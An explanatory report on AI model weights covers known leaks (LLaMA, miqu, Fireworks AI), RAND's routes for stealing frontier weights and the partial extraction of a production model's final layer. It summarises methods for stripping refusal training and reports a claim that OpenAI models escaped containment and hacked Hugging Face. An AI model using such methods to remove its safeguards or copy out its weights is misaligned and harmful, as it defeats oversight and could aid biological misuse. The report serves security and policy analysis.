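# Leaked and stolen AI model weights, and the comparison with digital piracy

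## What are model weights, and what does someone gain by copying them?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Developers store them as files, and anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep their best models closed, which means they share the weights only with their hosting companies and let customers use the models over a network. Closed weights can still be leaked or stolen, which is most worrying for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached at the time. In a study of how to protect such weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) called them a developer's "crown jewels", because whoever obtains them skips the data collection, research and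 computing that went into making them.

### From training to a file

A language model uses arithmetic to continue a text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using the model's weights, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The model's architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are and what order they run in, while the weights are the specific values used in the calculation.

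Before training, the weights are random numbers. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real token more likely. It then repeats the process with more text. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, went through 15.1 trillion tokens in the first and longest stage of training. Later stages adjust the same weights to make the model better at long tasks, using tools and following instructions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and saving the model means writing them to disk.

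The size of the file is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte. The largest K2-Horizon model has 379 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its file is 758 gigabytes. Storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation) shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at 51.8 gibibytes (a unit slightly larger than the gigabyte) with two bytes per parameter and 28.8 gibibytes with one.

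The best public guide to the size of a frontier model is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its benchmark results were close to those of the leading closed models of the time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). NVIDIA lists the weights as being in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, before counting the scaling factors that such formats also need. The biggest closed models may be larger. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes about 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That figure is a guess, but it would mean a file of 5 to 10 terabytes.

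Making such a file is expensive. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the cost of the most expensive single training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of the run for GPT-4 in 2023. The final run is also the smaller part of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models that it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025.

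Copying the trained weights costs almost nothing compared with training them. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to transfer, and they fit on a single two-terabyte drive. The copy is exact and performs as well as the original. A model of the same size that cost ten times as much to develop would take no longer to copy. This assumes that whoever is copying the file can already read it. For an intruder, getting that access is the hard part, and RAND's researchers thought the size of frontier weights also helps defenders, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a transfer of a few documents.

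### Holding the file and using the service

Most people who use a closed model never have access to its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and a data centre runs the model and returns the output. Every request therefore passes through machines that the developer or its host controls. The developer can log the request, and can run a second program over the request or the reply and block either one. It can also close the account, raise the price or retire the model. These controls matter more as models improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

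Someone who holds the weights has no account to lose, leaves no log that the developer can read, and faces only the filters they choose to install. They can keep the same version for as long as they like. Developers of open-weight models already "have no idea how they're being used", according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that such models can carry more risk than closed ones because they are hard to guard and monitor and cannot be withdrawn. He also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The two judgements are compatible, because the properties that worry people are the ones that make the file useful. For example, the privacy that helps a fraudster also helps a hospital that will not send patient records to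 an outside company.

Developers can let others use a model without giving them its weights. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gives vetted organisations early use of its models for finding security flaws, according to The Next Web.

Someone who holds a copy of the weights also avoids paying the developer's price, but still has to pay for hardware. When Kimi K3 came out, Willison found seven companies already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own rates of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. With a closed model, the saving would depend on the developer's profit margin. The LessWrong post estimates Anthropic's gross margin at 83 to 89 per cent, again based on assumed model sizes, and a holder could save that much only by running the model as efficiently as Anthropic does.

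### Removing the refusals

Copied weights do include one safeguard, the model's training to refuse certain requests. Because training works by changing the weights, someone who has a copy can try to remove this safeguard by changing them again.

The older way to remove a model's safety training is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples in which it complies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments with this method. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. Another group needed only about a hundred examples. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described a second method, which requires no training. The user runs the model on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, averages the internal activity in each case, and subtracts one average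 from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that tracks refusal. The user then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity along that direction, and most of the refusals disappear.

Newer models still have this weakness. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and was able to tamper with the safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Tech Policy Press reports that this can take minutes. Its article also describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused the request, but it doesn't show whether the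 instructions were accurate.

A developer could try to delete the dangerous knowledge itself, so that stripping the refusals would expose nothing. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested this with harmless stand-ins, factual recall and the ability to execute code. A method had to work on a finished model, survive both kinds of tampering and leave useful neighbouring skills intact, and none of those tested did all three. Leaving harmful topics out of the training data looks more robust, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which nevertheless rates the protections for open-weight models as immature. All of these results come from open-weight models, since researchers can get those, but the methods don't depend on the developer's consent, so the results should carry over to a stolen closed model. Such a model might even be easier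 to tamper with, because a developer that expects to keep its weights can rely on filters and has less reason to build in protection against tampering.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models share the weakness wherever the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. It cites an experiment in which ten hostile examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a fair objection to the common claim, made in *MAIAM*, that the attack is "far cheaper" with public weights, because $0.20 leaves little room for a lower price. The lasting difference is that OpenAI can screen the training examples customers upload, watch how they use the altered model, and delete it, but nobody can do any of this to a model on someone else's computer.

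### What the file leaves out

RAND wrote in 2024 that someone with a model's weights needed only its architecture and computing power for inference (running the model) to use it. Learning the architecture is a small obstacle. Moonshot AI lists the main features of Kimi K3's architecture in a short table, an engineer could memorize that much detail, and RAND's researchers thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

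The list has since grown, because developers now sell models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools. An agent needs a harness, the software that passes the model its instructions, runs the commands it issues and returns the results. A model can perform worse in a harness it wasn't trained with. The K2 Team had this problem with its largest model and added a final round of training partly to fix it. Serving software matters too. The same team built add-ons, separate from the weights, that make its models generate text up to 2.2 times faster. Good free serving programs exist, but somebody would have to adapt them to a closed model with an unusual design.

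A copy also doesn't include later improvements to the model. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters but scored 3.5 points higher on the Japanese financial exams of *JFinBench* (2026). Someone who copied K3 in July didn't get that improvement. They could try to train their copy further, but they would need their own data and skill.

Someone who copies the weights learns least about how to build the next model. The K2 Team, unusually, published everything behind its six models: 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs. Moonshot did not disclose the training data for Kimi K3, and a thief who took only the weights of a closed model would also lack its training data. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI used nine-tenths of its research computing in 2024 for something other than final training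 runs, much of it for finding out what works. The weights reflect those findings but don't record them. A rival can still get some help from the copied model by using it to generate training data for a new one.

### Five cases that people run together

News reports and policy debates often use "stolen", "leaked" and "copied" for quite different events. Two of the five events below involve no transfer of weights.

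| Case | What the other party gets | Does the developer agree? | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The weights | Yes, usually under a licence | No |
| Leak | The weights, spread beyond those allowed to hold them | No | No, once copies are public |
| Theft | The weights, which the thief may keep secret | No | Only by recovering every copy |
| Distillation | Outputs, which then serve to train a different model | Depends on the terms of service | It can block the accounts; the new model remains |
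| Stolen account access | Use of the service in someone else's name | No | Yes, by cancelling the login or key |

Leaks and thefts of model weights overlap. A thief who publishes the weights causes a leak, but a leak can also start with someone who was authorized to have the file and passed it on. A theft may also never lead to a leak, since a state that steals weights for its own use has strong reason to prevent one.

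Distillation causes the most argument. Anthropic has said that the Chinese company MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. An industry letter of July 2026 supporting open weights, which Willison quotes, defends distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation. Amodei wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation, but accepts that it yields a model some months behind the original, whereas someone who copies the weights has the original model itself. Someone with a stolen password gets only an ordinary customer's access, at another person's expense, with the filters and logging still in place.

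The comparison with digital piracy applies to weights that are leaked or stolen. People copied music, films and software on a vast scale despite copy protection, lawsuits and takedown notices. People who make the comparison conclude that, because model weights are also digital files, controls on them will fail in the same way and anyone who wants the models will get them.

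## Which models have leaked, and how did each get out?

Since 2022 at least five models have leaked to the public: an image model made by NovelAI, Meta's LLaMA, Stability AI's SDXL 0.9, a Mistral model that its leaker called "miqu", and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of them probably came from someone who had permission to hold a copy, not from hackers. The table also includes a break-in at the hosting company Fireworks AI in October 2026. The intruders reached some customers' weights, but no public copy is known.

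| Model and date | Who could hold the weights | How they got out | How fast they spread | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | NovelAI only | Break-in to its code repositories | Public within days | Announced the breach and complained to hosts |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Researchers approved by Meta | Someone posted a torrent | Public a week after the announcement | Sent takedown notices, then opened up its next model |
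| SDXL 0.9, July 2023 | Researchers approved by Stability AI | Probably someone with research access | Public about two weeks after the announcement | Released version 1.0 openly |
| miqu, January 2024 | Mistral and some early customers | A customer's employee uploaded a copy | Public at once | Confirmed the leak and asked for credit |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta and, probably, its launch partners | Unknown | Public about a day before release | Released it as planned |
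| Customers' models at Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Each customer, and Fireworks as host | Break-in with stolen credentials | No public copies known | Replaced credentials, told customers and police |

### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and making pictures with AI, run by Anlatan, a small American company. On 3 October 2022, Anlatan launched a generator for anime-style images on the service. It had built the generator by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights were already public, but it did not release the weights of its own version.

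Three days later an intruder got into the company's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and into other repositories. The weights and much of the code around them were soon circulating as a torrent, with links on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a torrent also sends pieces of it to others, so the download gets faster as more people join, and there is no central server to shut down.

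NovelAI quickly admitted the breach and described the loss as proprietary software and source code. It also seems to have tried to stop copies from spreading. A user's post on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces a copyright complaint that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November 2022. The company objected to a notebook on Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser, that people were using to distribute "leaked checkpoint" files (saved sets of weights). The post may be unreliable, because it appears beside a warning not to trust "random throwaway accounts" and a denial that Anlatan had sent the recipient any notice. But the complaint it quotes has reference numbers from Lumen, a public database of takedown notices, so anyone can look it up.

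By then hobbyists had merged the leaked model's weights with those of other Stable Diffusion models by averaging them. Many people believe that Anything V3, a popular anime model of late 2022, was made this way. Merging produces a new file with different numbers, so a search for exact copies of the stolen file would miss it.

### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta's researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. The smaller model was therefore far more capable than any model hobbyists could then run themselves.

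Meta published the code for running the models but restricted the weights. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial research labs could apply for the weights through an online form, and Meta said it would decide case by case. Successful applicants received a download link and a licence that prohibited commercial use. Once they had downloaded the complete files, only the licence restricted them from passing copies on.

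On 3 March, a week after the announcement, an anonymous 4chan user posted a torrent of all four models. The models total about 235 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and take roughly half an hour to transfer at one gigabit per second. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to the download instructions on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, saying it would save Meta bandwidth.

Nobody has publicly established who started the torrent. Meta reported no break-in, so the simplest explanation is that an approved applicant shared the files or someone obtained an applicant's link. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended the process as balancing responsibility and openness. It also sent takedown notices, which did not stop the copying.

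Even careful vetting might not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because a single recipient could make the weights public. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent with 100 recipients, 63 per cent with 1,000, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but Meta later said that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, so turning down most of them would still have left a large group.

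The restrictions soon made little practical difference. Hobbyists had a version running on home computers within about a week of the leak. Other developers tried to respect the licence but couldn't stop people from using leaked copies with their models. In the spring of 2023, for example, university researchers released Vicuna, a chatbot they had made by fine-tuning LLaMA. The licence did not let them republish Meta's weights, so they published only the differences between Meta's weights and their own, which users had to add to a copy of LLaMA. This worked just as well with a copy from the torrent.

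### The senators' letter to Meta

On 6 June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The senators, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), worried that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment, among other things. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the weights.

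Senators Hawley and Blumenthal put the word "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta had more or less published LLaMA. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a summary from Senator Josh Hawley's office, says Meta only "purported" to limit the model to approved researchers, and that its vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". The senators' letter called the distribution "unrestrained and permissive", as quoted in ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

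The senators also made a criticism that applies however strict the vetting was. According to Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern*, they wrote that Meta seemed not to have made "any meaningful risk assessment" before the release, even though wide distribution was a realistic prospect, "even if unauthorized". In other words, a company that gives a file to many strangers should ask what would happen if everyone had it. That standard seems right to me for any release like LLaMA's, and the arithmetic above supports it. A risk assessment might have found that the harm from wide distribution was small, so the standard doesn't imply that Meta should have kept the weights to itself.

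The senators also compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. When asked to write a note posing as someone's son and begging for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta's security, because LLaMA was a raw research model with no refusal training for a leak to defeat. It would have written the same note for a researcher Meta had approved.

Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Six weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leak may have made that decision easier, since restricting LLaMA had lost Meta goodwill without preventing the leak. But Meta had favoured open research for years, and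 there is no public evidence that the leak changed its mind.

### SDXL 0.9, miqu and Llama 3.1 405B

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, tried a similar arrangement a few months after Meta. It announced SDXL 0.9, a larger image model, on 22 June 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. By early July copies were circulating outside the programme. Someone with research access probably leaked them, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. Stability AI had already said it would publish a finished version that summer, and it released SDXL 1.0 openly on 26 July, about three weeks after the leak.

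Mistral, a French developer, had given a few early customers copies of a language model. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and links appeared on 4chan. Testers noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's paid models. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He said that it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2, and that the leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show which copy a file came from.

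Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider giving credit. Mistral had little to lose by responding this way, since it had better models on the way and got a good deal of publicity from the episode. The leaked files stored each weight in about five bits or fewer. Hobbyists converted them back to a 16-bit format to make fine-tuning easier, but this could not restore the precision that quantisation had removed.

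Llama 3.1 405B leaked on 22 July 2024, about a day before Meta published it. Copies appeared on Hugging Face and as a torrent, under the name "miqu-2". Nobody has explained how it leaked. Meta launched the model with more than 25 partners, including the largest cloud companies, and those that offered it on the first day must have had the weights in advance. The leaker could have worked for one of those partners or for Meta.

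The early copy was of little use. At two bytes per parameter, the model is about 810 gigabytes and takes 18 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. Many people who started downloading the leaked copy would have finished around the time Meta opened its own download page.

### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other companies and lets them train their own versions, so it stores weights that belong to its customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's two bulletins. In the first, Fireworks said the intruder had read keys and tokens that customers had stored for evaluation jobs, but that it had no evidence of access to customers' models. In the second, on 9 November, it said the intruder had also reached datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited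 set of accounts.

A second entry came in between. On 23 October attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they used the provider to get into those machines and run their own program, according to the company's notice, as reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that this entry exposed tens of thousands of files. Bloomberg's story, republished as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), links the incomplete models to the earlier entry, which would mean the intruder reached them with stolen credentials rather than through the cloud provider.

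"Incomplete" weights could be part of a finished model's file, which would not run without the rest, or a complete file saved partway through training, which would run but less well than the final model. The Chinese account *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) uses a phrase meaning "unfinished", which suggests the second. Fireworks has not named the customers whose weights the intruder reached or said how capable their models were.

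The attackers were probably after logins rather than the weights. Fireworks linked the activity to a criminal group that practises "LLMjacking", which means stealing logins for AI services and reselling the access while the victim pays the bill. Google's security researchers have seen such attacks run up fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, according to Greig. A criminal can sell a working login immediately, but would have to find a buyer for a half-trained customer model.

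Fireworks hired the incident-response firm Unit 42 and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also revoked or replaced the affected credentials, removed excess permissions and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. 杨 reports that the company temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. Fireworks has not said how the attackers got the first credentials.

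### Has anyone confirmed a theft?

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". Four of the five leaks fit this fairly easily. LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and miqu were probably leaked by people who were allowed to hold the weights but broke the terms by sharing them. One could call that insider theft, especially for miqu, but most people would call it a leak, and Bengio and colleagues treat "theft or leakage" as separate possibilities. Nobody knows how Llama 3.1 405B got out.

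Taken literally, the statement is wrong about NovelAI. An intruder broke in, the company confirmed the breach, and its weights ended up on the internet. The statement is more plausible as a claim about the models that the passage goes on to discuss, which are closed general-purpose models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. NovelAI's was a small image model built on free weights. It would be accurate to say that nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a *frontier* model's weights.

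No model weights got out in several 2026 incidents that were described as thefts or leaks. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in an incident database, covers the distillation of Claude by Chinese firms and an unrelated packaging mistake through which Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool. In April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that outsiders had reached Anthropic's restricted model by guessing where it was online. They were able to use the model but did not get a copy of it.

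Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models, was breached in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent carried out the attack from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models and did not report any stolen weights.

The Fireworks case is the closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights since the statement. The company has confirmed that criminals gained access to customers' weights, but not that they took a usable model. Nobody has suggested that those weights included a frontier model's. As of early December 2026, there is still no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights.

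### Why a secret theft would not be on the list

Of the five public leaks, NovelAI's began with a break-in and miqu's with an employee of a customer. The LLaMA and SDXL 0.9 leaks almost certainly began with people in research programmes. The Llama 3.1 405B leak is unexplained, though its timing suggests someone with early access. The Fireworks case was a second break-in. These cases don't show that trusted recipients are a bigger danger than hackers for every developer, because Meta and Stability AI gave their weights to many people, any of whom could leak them. Anthropic and OpenAI don't send their best models to researchers who fill in a form, which rules out the most common route and leaves employees, hosting companies and intruders.

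The list also includes only cases in which someone published the weights or the victim disclosed the theft. A state that stole a frontier model for its own use would not appear on it, because publishing the weights would help the state's rivals and alert the developer.

The developer might not notice either. An intruder with valid credentials looks much like an employee at work. Uber had given Fireworks access to some of its data, and when the attackers used that access to read drivers' licence details, none of Uber's alerts went off, according to David. Even a company that knows about a break-in can take weeks to work out what it lost. At first Fireworks had no evidence that the attackers had accessed customers' models, and it took about a month to confirm that they had. Notion, a Fireworks customer, says in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that Fireworks told it on 2 November that the attackers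 had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned Notion that they might also have reached real customer data, and they had.

A company that does discover a breach may not disclose it. In November 2025, a hacker got the music generator Suno's source code and, according to OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026), customer data. Nialler9's *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube, Deezer, podcasts* reports that Suno knew about the breach at the time and contained it, but said nothing publicly. The breach became public eight months later because the hacker disclosed it.

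## By what routes could a frontier model be stolen?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study mentioned above, has the fullest public list of ways to steal a frontier model's weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and identifies 38 routes, which it calls attack vectors. Most are on the list because someone had already used them in a real attack. Few of those attacks were on model weights, but most of the methods would work on any valuable file.

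### Five kinds of attacker

RAND groups attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation, and scores every route from 1 to 5 for each group. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. The last column below gives the number of routes that score 4 or 5.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Routes with at least a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
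| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 0 |
| Professional opportunist | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 2 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | 13 |
| State, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 18 |
| State, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 29 |

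Each of these scores gives the chance that a route brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a whole theft may take several such steps. The scores are for an average technology company with only basic security, and a frontier developer ought to be better protected. But each score also covers only one attempt, and RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year.

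The scores for states are the least certain. RAND's experts disagreed more about states than about criminals, and many of those with a national security background said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

RAND's nine categories of attack reduce to six families:

| Family | Routes | Easiest route | Weakest attacker with at least a 40% chance at it |
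|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in over a network | 18 | Tricking staff, or using old software flaws | Amateur |
| Insiders | 5 | Bribing or threatening an employee | Crime syndicate |
| Suppliers and hosts | 4 | Tampering with a product the developer uses | Crime syndicate |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving an infected device for staff to plug in | Crime syndicate |
| Side channels and eavesdropping | 2 | Tapping a line or a room | State, standard operation |
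| The public interface | 2 | Training another model on the outputs (distillation) | State, top-priority operation |

Nine of the 38 routes get the lowest score for crime syndicates and a higher one for states, so a developer that prepares only for criminals could ignore them. (RAND counts eight in its text, but its table shows nine.) They include planting someone in a job at the developer, gaining leverage over the company as an investor, and getting past the locks and cameras of a guarded building.

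### Breaking in

An intruder can exploit a software flaw, use somebody's login, undermine the system that checks logins, or find an unguarded copy of the weights. Real intrusions usually combine several of these. In one case that RAND describes, attackers got into the password manager LastPass through a media program on an employee's home computer. The program had a known flaw, which an update had fixed more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was still vulnerable. The attackers exploited the flaw to record the employee's password, then used the password to open the company's sensitive files.

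Better-funded attackers can use zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. In 2024 RAND put their market price at $10,000 to $2.5 million each. States also have cheaper ways to get them. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence there to report new flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. He also calls the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure", because companies have built it in a hurry and on top of a lot of other people's code.

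Unguarded copies are a particular problem for weights. Training produces many intermediate versions of a model, and researchers may copy one to a less secure machine for an experiment and forget about it. RAND estimates that a criminal group has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting an extra copy of sensitive data, and that a state has a chance of more than 80 per cent.

An AI agent carried out the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which otherwise followed the usual pattern. According to Hugging Face, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The agent took control of that machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's log of the attack has more than 17,000 entries. OpenAI then said that its own models had broken out of containment and attacked Hugging Face (Palmer, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models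 Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*). RAND measures attackers in people and months. An agent like this replaces much of that labour, so a small group may now be able to do what took a large one in 2024. A model with such skills might also copy its own weights out, although Hugging Face's account mentions only access to datasets and credentials.

### Insiders, suppliers and hosts

An employee who works with the weights already has much of the access an intruder would need to gain. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Bribery and extortion each score 4 for crime syndicates. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for crime syndicates, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority one.

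An adversary can make recruiting an insider less risky by hiding its identity. RAND points out that the adversary can pose as someone the employee would like to help. For instance, an engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive might copy a file for a transparency campaign that is really run by a foreign intelligence service.

An attacker can also go through a company that the developer depends on. The best-known example is the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Nevo, the attackers hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' software updates, which 18,000 organisations installed. They then chose more than 200 of these organisations to break into, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went undetected for about 14 months. AI developers also depend on shared software. In December 2022,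 attackers slipped a malicious component into a preview version of PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for training models, and it collected sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

Hosting companies need the weights themselves, so a developer that sells its model through several cloud companies has to trust the staff, security and suppliers of each one. In 2026, customers of the hosting company Fireworks AI learned that it had been breached. RAND estimates that a crime syndicate has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of getting in through a vendor that holds a company's information, and that a top-priority state operation has a 60 to 80 per cent chance.

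### Physical access and side channels

Physical attacks range from leaving an infected USB stick in a car park to seizing a building. Even the simplest ones work well. Nevo says that infected USB sticks have got into several American nuclear sites, and that anyone can buy a charging cable for $180 that hides a remote-control device. A thief with physical access can also carry the weights out on a drive, which avoids sending them over a network where the transfer could be logged.

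RAND gives military takeover the lowest scores of any physical route, 20 to 40 per cent even for a top-priority state operation. Soldiers could enter a data centre without much trouble, but the scores include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, and an attack on another country's data centre would probably bring retaliation. A government faces less risk of retaliation at home. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, for example, soldiers broke into data centres across the country.

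Side channels are the physical traces a computer gives off as it works, such as heat, noise and changes in power use. Nevo gives the example of RSA, a common encryption method that involves multiplying and squaring numbers. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who can measure the power use closely enough can work out the secret key. Someone running a program on a shared cloud server can sometimes learn about other programs on it in similar ways.

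Many experts think that weights are far too large to steal through a side channel. At 100 bits per second, a rate invented for illustration, leaking a one-terabyte file would take about 2,500 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds. The realistic danger is that an attacker uses a side channel to get a key or password, then gets the weights some other way. RAND gives side-channel attacks a score of 1 for criminals, 2 for standard state operations and 3 for top-priority ones.

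### Recovering weights through the public interface

Every reply from a closed model depends on its weights, so a customer who studied enough replies could in theory work out some of the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for one layer of several commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the model's internal state, a list of *h* numbers, by a matrix **W** with one row per token. The vocabulary has far more than *h* tokens, but each list of scores depends only on those *h* numbers. If someone collects the full scores for many different prompts, at most *h* of the lists are independent, and the rest are combinations of them. Counting the independent lists gives *h*, the model's width. The same lists also give **W**, except for an unknown change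 of coordinates.

Carlini and colleagues reconstructed full lists of scores from the partial results that OpenAI's interface returned. They used these to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

A thief could do little with that one layer. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a width of 8,000 (round numbers chosen for illustration), the last layer would hold 1.2 billion weights, about 0.1 per cent of the total. The method works only because the last layer is a plain multiplication whose results customers can partly see. The earlier layers apply more complicated functions, and customers cannot see their results.

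RAND's experts disagreed widely about whether anyone could extract a complete model, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Their average scores were 1 for crime syndicates, 2 for standard state operations and 3 for top-priority ones. RAND also lists distillation here, but that produces a different model without copying the original's weights.

### Why size seemed to be a protection

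Most of these routes get an attacker as far as the weights, but the attacker still has to get them out. RAND's researchers expected the weights' size to make this harder, and more so as models grew. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, but RAND's follow-up about research know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some discoveries.

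The machines that run a language model also send out very little data if they produce only text. A customer who receives ten pages a day gets about 30 kilobytes, so 33 million such customers together receive about one terabyte a day. A one-terabyte transfer to a single address should stand out.

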